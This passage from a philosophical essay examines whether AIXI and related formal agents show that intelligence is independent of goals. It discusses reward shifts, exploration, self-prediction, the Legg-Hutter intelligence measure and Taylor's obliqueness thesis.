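Suppose the goal is for a robot to reach the kitchen. Whatever its software, a robot whose wheels can only roll towards the kitchen will succeed, and a robot without wheels will fail. Bennett concludes that intelligence depends on the body. He then keeps the software and body fixed and varies the environment. A robot that always ends up in the kitchen succeeds if the goal is to reach the kitchen and fails if it is to reach the hall. So the body is tied to goals, and on his view intelligence is tied to them through the body.

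One difficulty is that a reference machine is not much like a body. A robot's wheels determine what happens when its software sends a command, whereas AIXI's reference machine determines only the starting weights of its hypotheses. With the indifference prior, AIXI believes that something may be swapping its buttons, even though they work normally. Faulty wiring in a body would actually swap them. Leike and Hutter's proof therefore shows that AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior beliefs. Even a dogmatic AIXI may change course when its expected reward falls far enough, so Bennett is wrong to claim that the reference machine determines everything AIXI does.

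The formal argument also places the goal outside the agent. Bennett counts the engineer who builds an AI for some purpose as part of its environment, and *f*₃ records whether the robot's behaviour serves that purpose. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about the agent's own final goal. A robot that always rolls into the kitchen would satisfy someone who wanted it there, whether the robot was looking for dirt, warmth or nothing at all.

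Bennett has a more ambitious reason for thinking that bodies have goals. As the world changes, it eliminates whatever fails to preserve itself, and he treats this as the source of all other goals. But this applies to every physical thing. Bennett himself says a rock persists through many changes in its surroundings, yet a rock doesn't plan how to persist, so it has no final goal in Bostrom's sense. AIXI's reference machine hasn't survived any such process, because it is a mathematical object that someone picked.

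Intelligence could be independent of goals even if intelligence depends on the body and the body depends on goals. Suppose someone tosses two coins and writes both results on a card. The card depends on both coins, but the coins are independent of each other. Similarly, one feature of a body could affect how well an agent plans, while another affects what the agent wants.

Testing for a dependence on goals would require keeping the machine fixed and changing the agent's goal. With the dogmatic machine, an agent that maximises reward circles the rug. If its designer replaced the reward with a utility function that counts blank observations, the agent would leave the rug immediately, because it would have a 10 in 11 chance of reaching a hell full of them. So even though the machine determines what the agent expects, the designer can still choose its goal.

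Bennett is right that an agent with a given machine will do better at some goals than at others. The dogmatic robot is excellent at circling the rug but would be very bad at cleaning the rest of the flat. Giving an agent a new goal may therefore make it less successful. This is a good objection to the view that any single agent would be equally capable whatever its goal.

Bennett argues against what he calls the strong orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are independent. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, instead makes a claim about which agents can exist, which allows a different machine for every goal. His strong form adds that there is no extra difficulty in having an intelligent agent pursue a given goal, beyond working out how to achieve it. He imagines an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Humans did not evolve to make paperclips,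 but they would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them.

### Scoring the predictor

The two traders behave the same way, and so do the two robots, but someone who can read their predictions can tell each pair apart. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A predictor that always gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit per day, and one that always gives 0.8 averages about 1.32 bits. Neither number depends on what umbrellas are worth, so a score for the predictive part of intelligence need not depend on any goal.

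AIXI's definition keeps the universal mixture separate from reward, so one can give the mixture a history, read off its probabilities and compare them with what happened next. This is a reply both to the rescaling problem and to Bennett, whose formula classes software, body and goal together as a success or a failure.

If the robot with the false fear and the robot with the unusual goal both supply records of their own circling, their predictors get identical scores. The scores differ only on a record from a robot that left the rug. At the first percept that isn't blank, the fearful robot's predictor gives what happened one eleventh of the probability that the other predictor gives it, so its score is worse by log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. That percept also rules out hell, so the two predictors give the same probabilities from then on.

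By contrast, the indifference prior would predict the agent's own record badly. Suppose left always turns on the red light, right always turns on the blue light, and the agent presses the buttons in random order. The ordinary predictor soon learns the connection. The predictor with the indifference prior keeps giving red and blue about equal probability, so its log loss is about 1 bit at every press.

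This method works only if the agent has a predictor that an observer can find and read. An agent that looks up its actions in a table contains no probabilities to score, so an observer could still describe it with any of the rescaled pairs. The score also doesn't measure planning, and even a small difference in score can matter a great deal. The fearful robot would make a single error of 3.5 bits if it left the rug, but the mistaken belief behind that error keeps it there, so it never makes the error and keeps earning 0.3 per step when it could earn 1.

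## How reward affects what AIXI comes to know

Even with an ordinary prior, an agent can get stuck like the fearful robot on its rug. AIXI's rule for updating its beliefs doesn't depend on its goal, but AIXI chooses actions to gain reward, and those actions affect what it observes. Two agents with the same prior and learning rule can therefore end up with different knowledge if their goals differ.

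### Two levers

Suppose an agent has two levers and will act for 20 steps. It knows that lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever 2 gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the possibility that it always gives 1.

Pulling lever 1 for the whole of its life would earn the agent 12. It could instead try lever 2 once and then stay with whichever lever is better. If lever 2 pays, this earns 20. If it doesn't, the agent has wasted one step and earns 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 from the rest. The expected reward is

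0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 11.4 = 11.83

This is less than 12, so AIXI pulls lever 1. Testing lever 2 later is worth even less, because fewer steps remain in which to benefit from a good result. AIXI therefore pulls lever 1 all 20 times, and at the end it still assigns a probability of 0.05 to lever 2 giving a reward. If lever 2 would have given one, AIXI has missed out on a reward of 8, even though none of its predictions were wrong.

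Slightly different rewards would have led AIXI to learn more. If lever 1 gave a reward of 0.5, AIXI's expected total reward would be 10.025 if it tried lever 2 first and 10 if it ignored lever 2, so it would try lever 2. It would also try lever 2 under the original rewards if it had at least 29 steps left. Neither change affects its initial beliefs about lever 2.

An agent with the same prior could instead choose each action for the information it expects from the next percept. Its uncertainty about lever 2 is about 0.29 bits. Pulling lever 2 once would remove all of it, while pulling lever 1 would remove none, so the agent pulls lever 2 first. It then knows what both levers do, but has no reason to prefer the one that gives more reward.

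*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the true environment is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, the agent's estimate of the reward it will get from its own policy converges to the true value. The theorem does not cover policies that the agent doesn't follow. Similarly, someone who always drives to work by the same road learns how long that road takes, but not whether another would be faster.

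### Orseau's result

AIXI ignored lever 2 partly because its lifetime was only 20 steps. But Orseau showed in 2010 that even with unlimited time, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment in that class, the expected future reward from its policy approaches that of the best possible policy.

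The proof uses an agent that can either stay where it is, for a reward of 1/2 per step, or walk down a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to the start. The agent discounts future rewards, and the corridor gets longer over time, so that if the agent enters at step *t*, the steps after it comes out carry at most 1/*t* of the weight it gives to the future. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the corridor takes 44 steps when entered at step 100 and 66 at step 1,000.

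Suppose AIXI kept entering the corridor forever. At each entry, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/*t*, which approaches 0. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so its estimate at these entries would also approach 0. But the true hypothesis has some prior weight *w*, and its posterior weight never falls below *w* because the environment is deterministic and the hypothesis predicts every percept correctly. Under that hypothesis, staying put has a value of 1/2, so AIXI's estimate for its best policy can't fall below *w*/2. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop entering the corridor.

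Another computable environment looks the same up to that step, but from then on the corridor gives a reward of 1 at every step. In that environment AIXI keeps earning 1/2 and never finds out that it could earn 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". This result holds for every universal prior and, unlike a dogmatic prior, doesn't require a specially chosen reference machine.

The problem lies in how AIXI explores, not in its predictor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent that maximises expected reward as AIXI does could become asymptotically optimal if it started from a history generated by another policy that had explored enough. AIXI's own policy doesn't produce such a history. Asymptotic optimality is also a very demanding standard. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet the strictest version of it in all computable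 environments, since an agent would have to keep checking forever whether something had changed.

### Adding exploration

One remedy is to have the agent maximise its information gain, as KL-KSA does in the gridworld experiments. Such an agent has no reason to stop exploring while it can still learn something. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a theorem by Orseau and colleagues that it also learns the value of policies it doesn't follow.

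Lattimore's BayesExp combines this agent with AIXI. It calculates how much information it could gain within its planning horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it acts as AIXI would for one step. The threshold gradually falls to zero. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, BayesExp would try lever 2 immediately, because it could gain 0.29 bits. Its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero if its horizon doesn't grow too quickly.

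Another remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If the agent with two levers drew a hypothesis before every pull, it would have a 5% chance of trying lever 2 on each pull until it first did so. Its chance of trying lever 2 at least once in 20 pulls would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling approaches zero in the long run.

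However, an agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that stays with the first lever loses 1 compared with the best possible result. Thompson sampling tries the other levers one after another and loses about 50 on average. Some mistakes are also permanent. If one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, no amount of later exploration can help an agent that has pressed the wrong one.

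AIXI estimates that it would lose 0.17 by trying lever 2, so its ignorance of that lever is not a mistake in pursuing reward. BayesExp and Thompson sampling keep the same predictor but change how the agent chooses actions, which sometimes makes it give up expected reward.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

As in Solomonoff induction, some programs in AIXI's mixture never produce their next output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept has no new history to respond to, so it takes no further actions.

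AIXI's expected reward is a sum over percepts, so the missing probability adds nothing to it. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent behaves exactly as it would if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step, even if nobody explicitly assigns death that value.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example that they call the "perilous" environment. A safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* counts 2^(−*t*) times its size. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risky action has a probability of 2^(−*t*) of receiving the reward at step *t*, so this policy is worth

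2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for the safe action to −2 and the reward for the risky one to −1. The safe policy then has a value of −2 and the risky policy a value of −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

If the interaction never ended, subtracting 3 from every reward would lower the value of every policy by 3 without changing their order. In the perilous environment, the safe policy's value falls by 3, but the risky policy's value falls by only 1, because the subtraction applies only to steps that the agent survives and the value of death stays at 0. If the designer made death an explicit state and subtracted 3 from its reward too, the risky policy would be worth −7/3, and the agent would choose the safe policy again.

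Martin and colleagues prove a more general version of this for an agent that knows its environment. The agent avoids an action that means certain death if no reward is negative and another action has a positive value, but takes such an action as soon as one is available if all rewards are negative. They suggest that a designer could use this as a tripwire by building an agent that would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

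The shift can also change what AIXI learns. Suppose AIXI is 99% sure that the risky action is as dangerous as described, and assigns 1% probability to it being harmless, with the same reward. With the original rewards, AIXI always plays safe, so it never tests this belief. With the lower rewards, it always takes the risk, and each time it survives, the odds that the action is harmless double. After seven survivals, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 128:99, so AIXI considers the action more likely harmless than dangerous, even if it is dangerous.

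No experience can correct this mistake, because the only evidence for the dangerous version would be the agent's death, after which it can't learn. Martin and colleagues show that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it has no reason to stop believing that the fall would be fatal.

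Missing probability can also mislead a knowledge-seeking agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a choice between two actions, only one of which could show which of two hypotheses is true. This informative action produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the uninformative one does so with probability 0.5. An agent that seeks improbable percepts, such as Shannon-KSA, values the informative action at about 0.43 and the uninformative one at 0.5, so it picks the uninformative one.

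### Death or ignorance

The missing probability need not represent death. Leike and Hutter call it mainly a technical trick and say their results don't depend on how it is interpreted. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and they consider ignorance an equally natural interpretation. On this view, a program that stops producing output has only failed to predict what comes next, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

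An agent that interprets it this way has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter study choosing actions with the Choquet integral, which assigns each policy its lowest expected utility across the set. If the only possible rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the agent takes the risk even with the original rewards.

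A third option, which Solomonoff proposed, is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, this amounts to assuming that the interaction never ends.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Safe policy, rewards lowered by 3 | Risky policy, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
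| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The choice depends on the shift only under the first treatment. Under the second, the worst possible reward falls with all the others, so every policy loses 3. When the lowest possible reward is 0, as in AIXI's usual range of 0 to 1, assuming the worst gives the same values as assuming death.

Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The table shows that even when prediction and reward are separated, the two together do not fully determine what an agent prefers. Someone also has to decide what to do when the predictor gives no answer. If the missing answer is interpreted as death, this means deciding how good or bad it is for the agent's history to end. Utility-based AIXI makes this decision explicit because its utility function also covers histories that end.

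### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts percepts but not its own actions. Its programs take the actions as input, so an action by itself does not change the probability of any hypothesis. Newer versions also predict their own actions. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this but still treats itself as separate from its environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with "universes", each containing the agent and everything around it. The agent predicts its actions and percepts together, using a prior that gives simpler universes higher probability. A universe with two similar agents is usually simpler than one with two different agents. For example, if describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, an exact copy adds only a few, while an unrelated agent might add another 1,000. An agent with this prior therefore tends to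 expect others to resemble it, and its own actions become evidence about what they will do.

This can change which action seems best. Suppose an agent and its copy each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability *q* values cooperating at 3*q* and defecting at *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so it cooperates if *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. This second agent follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates each action by the reward the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action.

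AIXI's goal affects its beliefs only through the percepts that its actions bring. An agent that also predicts its own actions treats each action as evidence. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.9 to agents of this type cooperating, and another assigns 0.3. When the agent cooperates, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second triple before any percept arrives. Because the agent's goal helps determine whether it cooperates, two agents with the same prior but different goals can disagree about the world even if they have received the same percepts.

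The updating rule still contains no goal, since a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting actions and percepts well. But a self-predicting agent's goal is harder to change without disturbing its knowledge. Swapping the values of red and blue left all the two-button agent's probabilities as accurate as before. A self-predicting agent that had learned to expect itself to press left would be wrong about its own behaviour after the swap. As it saw itself pressing right, it might also wrongly conclude that similar agents elsewhere had begun to do the same.

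## Whether the split shows that intelligence is goal-neutral

The argument from AIXI to goal-neutral intelligence has three premises and two conclusions:

1. AIXI's predictor contains no goal.
2. A designer can join any goal to this predictor.
3. The resulting agent is maximally intelligent, whatever the goal.
4. So intelligence can go with any goal.
5. So intelligence is goal-neutral.

The first premise is true of the universal prior and its update rule. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense also includes planning, but AIXI's planning doesn't depend on any particular goal either.

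The second premise is too strong. AIXI takes only a reward, its utility-based version takes only continuous functions of the history, and a goal about the world also needs a rule for finding its objects in every hypothesis. The premise is true if "any goal" is changed to "any of a very wide class of goals", but the conclusions are then weakened in the same way. This weaker version is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which covers only "more or less any" goal.

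The third premise depends on what "intelligent" means. The best-known formal measure of intelligence makes it false.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed their measure in 2007. As Legg and Joel Veness recount in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version runs a policy π in every computable environment μ and adds up the results:

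Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here *V*(π, μ) is the policy's expected reward in the environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. The sum equals the policy's expected reward under the universal mixture before any percept arrives. AIXI maximises this quantity, so it gets the highest possible score by definition.

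A small example shows how the measure treats different goals. Suppose there are only two environments, and in each the agent presses a left or right button ten times. The first has a 2-bit program, so its weight is 1/4, and pressing left gives a reward of 1 while pressing right gives 0. The second has a 3-bit program, so its weight is 1/8, and the rewards are reversed.

| Policy | Average reward, first environment | Average reward, second environment | Score |
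|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward: start with left, switch if it gives 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3625 |
| Always press left | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Press at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Minimise reward: start with right, switch if it gives 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |

After one press, the maximiser and the minimiser both know which environment they are in, and both use that knowledge perfectly. Yet the minimiser gets the lowest possible score. Even an agent that always presses left, and so never uses what it learns, scores far higher.

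Leike and Hutter point out that the same is true of the full measure. An agent that minimises expected reward under the same mixture, which they call AIXI's "twin sister", gets the lowest possible score. They add that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns a minimiser into a maximiser.

The measure covers a great many goals, since the environments include every computable way of giving rewards. But these goals belong to the environments. An agent scores well only if it takes up whatever task the environment rewards, so the measure allows little variation in what the agent itself wants.

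*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to rewards between −1 and 1. It defines the dual of an agent as one that acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. If the reference machine gives every environment the same program length as its mirror image, in which all rewards have the opposite sign, the dual's score is exactly the negative of the original's. One can build such a machine by starting every program with an extra bit that determines whether the rewards keep their sign.

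They also argue informally that this symmetry is natural. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, then behaves like the original on heads and like the dual on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual but changes nothing that matters, so the two should have the same score. If an agent and its dual can have the same score only when that score is 0, the coin-tossing agent scores 0, and the original and the dual must average 0. Alexander and Hutter accept that some agents then have negative intelligence, because they reason that if intelligence is the ability to collect rewards, an agent that collects punishments should score below 0.

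On a symmetric machine, any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards scores 0, which is worse for the third premise than the minimiser's low score. Such an agent behaves identically in an environment and in its mirror image, so the two results cancel. An agent that maximised the number of paperclips in its images and ignored rewards, even as evidence, would score 0 however well it predicted and planned, the same score as an agent that always pressed the same button.

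The orthogonality thesis doesn't use this measure of intelligence. By Bostrom's definition, the minimiser is as intelligent as AIXI, since it has the same predictor and planner. Armstrong likewise asks whether an agent can achieve its own goals in general situations. The measure therefore doesn't refute the existence claim. If it did define intelligence, the claim would fail for the paperclip agent. The minimiser arguably still wouldn't be a counterexample, because minimising expected reward would then mean minimising its own intelligence, and Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence. But defenders of the existence claim can't cite AIXI's top score as proof that an agent with its predictor and planner is maximally intelligent whatever its goal.

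### How the reference machine changes the scores

AIXI gets the top score only if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure. Leike and Hutter show that when the machines differ, a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.

One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a measure on which it scores badly. For example, the measure could give 99% of its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A suitable choice of machine can bring any computable policy, including "do nothing", arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

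Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence might be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for instance, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. But anyone who picks a machine is deciding which tasks matter most, so the measure is no more neutral between tasks than that choice.

A high score also doesn't require AIXI's separation of beliefs from reward. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing its first actions in a table. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's responses to every history of up to 44 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be unimaginably large and contain neither a predictor nor a goal.

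Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the measure in 2026 to explain what lies between human-level AI and AIXI, which they place at the top of a continuum of machine intelligence. They call this use "not literal" and define the levels by comparison with people. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would, at the least, reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Since the definition concerns abilities, an agent that wanted only paperclips might still meet it.

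Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight, although a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Either change would probably make the measure a better guide to useful systems, but it would build human interests into the definition of intelligence.

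### Scoring an agent by its own goal

If the trouble with the Legg-Hutter measure is that it scores every agent by reward, one could try scoring each agent by its own goal. Alexander and Hutter take a small step in this direction when they consider the absolute value of the score as an alternative measure. On a symmetric machine, this gives the reward minimiser the same score as AIXI, but the paperclip agent's score is still 0.

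A more general repair replaces the reward in the formula with the agent's own utility function. The score is then the expected utility of the agent's policy under the universal mixture, the quantity that Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI maximises. In the example with two environments, the minimiser values each press at 1 − *r*, so its score is 0.3625, the same as the maximiser's.

This makes the third premise true, but only by definition, because the formula for utility-based AIXI selects whichever policy best achieves its goal. Scores for different goals also aren't comparable. An agent whose goal is for the sun to rise each morning will get an excellent score without doing anything. One could rescale the scores so that the worst policy for each goal gets 0 and the best gets 1, but that is impossible when every policy does equally well.

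An observer also has to know what the agent's goal is. If observers may choose the goal after watching the behaviour, they can say that a stone perfectly achieves the goal of lying still. Armstrong proposes a definition he calls "somewhat informal", in which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. This excludes the stone, which stays wherever someone puts it, but includes a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Utility-based AIXI avoids the difficulty because its designer wrote the utility function, but the difficulty remains for any agent that lacks such a function.

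### Whether the separation is an assumption

Even if AIXI counts as maximally intelligent with each goal, the split between prediction and reward may just be an artifact of Hutter's framework. He starts from an agent that maximises expected reward, and anyone who starts there has already separated the agent's probabilities from its values. Genewein and colleagues argue that the universal prior and Bayesian updating follow from first principles, but they don't derive the aim of maximising reward, which is part of the problem AIXI is meant to solve.

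A reader made a related point in a comment on Jessica Taylor's 2024 post *The Obliqueness Thesis*. The reader accepted that any utility function is compatible with any probability distribution in the standard theory of rational choice, but called this a weak constraint. The theory may leave out further constraints on which goals go with which beliefs.

The objection matters most to people who think that good reasoning can correct goals. Suppose AIXI could predict every argument a moral philosopher would make and how each listener would respond. It would use this knowledge only to forecast percepts, because no step in its formula lets a belief change what it maximises. Someone who expects a superintelligence to improve its goals by reasoning can reply that Hutter never gave AIXI a way to do so, and that its failure is therefore no evidence about agents that can.

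The reply is that one consistent model is enough to prove an existence claim. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that Euclid's parallel postulate doesn't follow from his other axioms by constructing geometries in which those axioms hold and the postulate fails. The proof is valid even though they designed these geometries to break the postulate. In the same way, a utility-based AIXI whose goal is to make paperclips can show that superb prediction and planning don't require any other goal, even though its designer chose the paperclip goal.

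Anyone who counts the ability to correct one's goals as part of intelligence will deny that AIXI is fully intelligent, but that is a disagreement about the definition of intelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the reply works and the existence claim still holds. The design claim also holds in its theoretical form, because of utility-based AIXI. But AIXI does not support the claim that intelligence in general is goal-neutral, because a model that assumes separate parts is no evidence that other intelligent agents have them.

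### From possible agents to favoured goals

The last step of the argument is half right. Goal-neutral intelligence would neither include nor favour any particular final goal. The existence claim shows that intelligence includes no such goal, but it doesn't show that intelligence favours none. If high intelligence included kindness, every highly intelligent agent would be kind, and the existence claim implies that a highly intelligent agent could lack kindness.

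The existence claim does not show how common different combinations of intelligence and goals are, so it leaves open whether intelligence favours some goals over others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes advocates of work on AI risk for defending the modest claim that almost any motivation could go with high intelligence, and then treating it as support for the much bolder claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI.

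Taylor offers a way to make "favours" precise. She considers the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, Yudkowsky's claim that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. She takes this to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the programs for its intelligence and its goal combined, plus a constant. One can then weight agents by program length, as the universal prior weights hypotheses.

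Suppose the goal of making paperclips takes 10 bits to specify and the goal of finding beautiful proofs takes 30. If an agent's total length is the length of its goal plus the length of the rest of its program, paperclip agents outweigh proof agents by 2^20, or about a million, to one. This ratio is the same at every level of intelligence. So although the weighting favours simple goals, learning how intelligent an agent is wouldn't help you guess which of the two goals it has.

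If the program of a highly intelligent agent already contains a lot of mathematics, the goal of finding beautiful proofs can reuse it and adds only 15 bits. The ratio then falls to 2^5 (32) to one among highly intelligent agents, while it is still a million to one among the others. Every combination of intelligence and goal is still possible, but highly intelligent agents are now more likely than the others to have the goal of finding beautiful proofs.

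Full goal-neutrality therefore requires the total length to be the sum of the separate lengths. Utility-based AIXI roughly fits this pattern, since its definition consists of one short formula and a utility function. But it fits partly because AIXI starts with no knowledge of mathematics or anything else, so its definition contains nothing for a goal to reuse. AIXI can learn everything from experience by checking every possible program, which an agent with limited computing power can't do.

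### Limited computing power

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, uses only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* operations per step. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates this reward. At each step, it runs every program with such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

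There are about 2^*l* programs to run, so a step takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* operations. With *l* = 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, this is at least 1.3 × 10^30 operations. A computer that performed 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program took only one operation. With *l* = 1,000, the number of operations exceeds 10^300.

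AIXItl needs no more computation for one reward signal than for another, so it gives no reason to think that limited computing power favours some goals. However, it lacks AIXI's clean split between prediction and reward. The programs it compares may work in any way, and the one it selects could have its knowledge and aims thoroughly mixed together. AIXItl therefore lends some support to the existence claim but very little to the design claim.

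Goals also use resources. AIXI could have one of the overcomplicated goals that Armstrong excludes, such as one that takes twenty years to check, and lose nothing, because its calculations take no time. But if an agent has only 1,000 kilobytes of memory, a 900-kilobyte goal leaves 100 for everything else, compared with 999 for a 1-kilobyte goal. Armstrong's existence claim still holds because it excludes overcomplicated goals. However, a bounded agent's goal and its intelligence have to fit in the same memory, so intelligence can be close to goal-neutral only among goals that are small compared with the agent.

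Armstrong uses a thought experiment to get from AIXI and AIXItl to an agent that could physically exist. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with the same impossible resources and some goal *G*, whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. The super-agent is intelligent enough to design the most effective agent that physical limits allow. That agent could exist even though its designer couldn't, so the world could contain a highly intelligent agent with goal *G*.

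The argument's weak point is the word "effective". The super-agent would find the best feasible design for *G*, but that design might still be poor. The thought experiment shows that an ideal designer could find a highly intelligent agent with goal *G* if one is physically possible, but it doesn't show that one is possible. Armstrong himself states the argument conditionally, saying that the AI can exist if the super-agent can succeed.

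Armstrong supports the missing step by listing what someone who denies it must believe. They must believe that for some goal *G*, a human society could not design an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. The motive could be a threat from a powerful, truthful being who promises that nobody will ever run the agent. They must also believe that no pattern of reinforcement learning or course of evolution could produce such an agent, and that a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not do so itself. Armstrong finds this last claim contrary to everything we know about human nature.

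The list is persuasive about competence, since people can pursue strange ends when they have a reason to, but it is less persuasive about final goals. A society that made paperclips under threat would still have survival as its goal. Similarly, the agent that best achieves *G* need not want *G*. A farmer gets milk from cows that have no interest in supplying it. Armstrong's informal definition avoids this problem by counting any outcome that an agent reliably brings about as its goal, but then the society under threat has paperclips as a goal too. On Bostrom's definition of a final goal, the existence claim is very plausible for physically possible agents, but Armstrong hasn't proved it.

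The design claim is weaker when resources are limited. Because full generality takes so much computation, *Orthogonality is Expensive* places full separation of goals from intelligence at one end of a trade-off, and practical designs can fall anywhere along it. This doesn't affect the existence claim, but it does mean that changing a practical agent's goal would usually make the agent less capable, at least until it had learned more.

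### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and a "diagonal" view, inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, on which final goals converge as intelligence increases. *The Obliqueness Thesis* argues that agents do not in general divide into beliefs that intelligence settles and goals that it leaves free. She calls the relationship "oblique" because, in her view, goals are neither independent of intelligence nor bound to converge as it increases.

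She argues against the diagonal view partly because an agent like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent, although she notes some unknowns, such as how distant parts of it would coordinate. She adds that even beliefs do not fully converge, because logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, can settle on almost any probability for a statement that nobody can prove or disprove.

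Taylor's argument against strong orthogonality is that some goals are available only to agents with certain abilities. An animal whose brain is too simple for it to be social is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. One reader objected that people often have goals they can't achieve. Taylor replied that she meant something else, and the reader then took her point to be about understanding a goal rather than achieving it.

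This argument limits which goals less intelligent agents can have. It therefore counts against Bostrom's original wording, which covers more or less any level of intelligence. It also counts against Armstrong's remark that lower levels need no separate argument because one can always make an agent less capable. An agent made too much less capable may no longer understand its goal. Armstrong's narrowed thesis is unaffected, because it concerns only highly intelligent agents.

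Taylor also argues that an agent may go through what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis as it becomes more intelligent. Translating its goal into the new model of the world would be easy if that model only added detail to the old one. But relativity contradicts Newton's physics, and someone who discovers that a house has more rooms than they thought, connected differently, can't just add the new rooms to the old plan. The translation then has to distort something. One could choose the translation with the least distortion, as de Blanc's method does, but Taylor doubts that rationality can determine how to measure distortion, and thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference.

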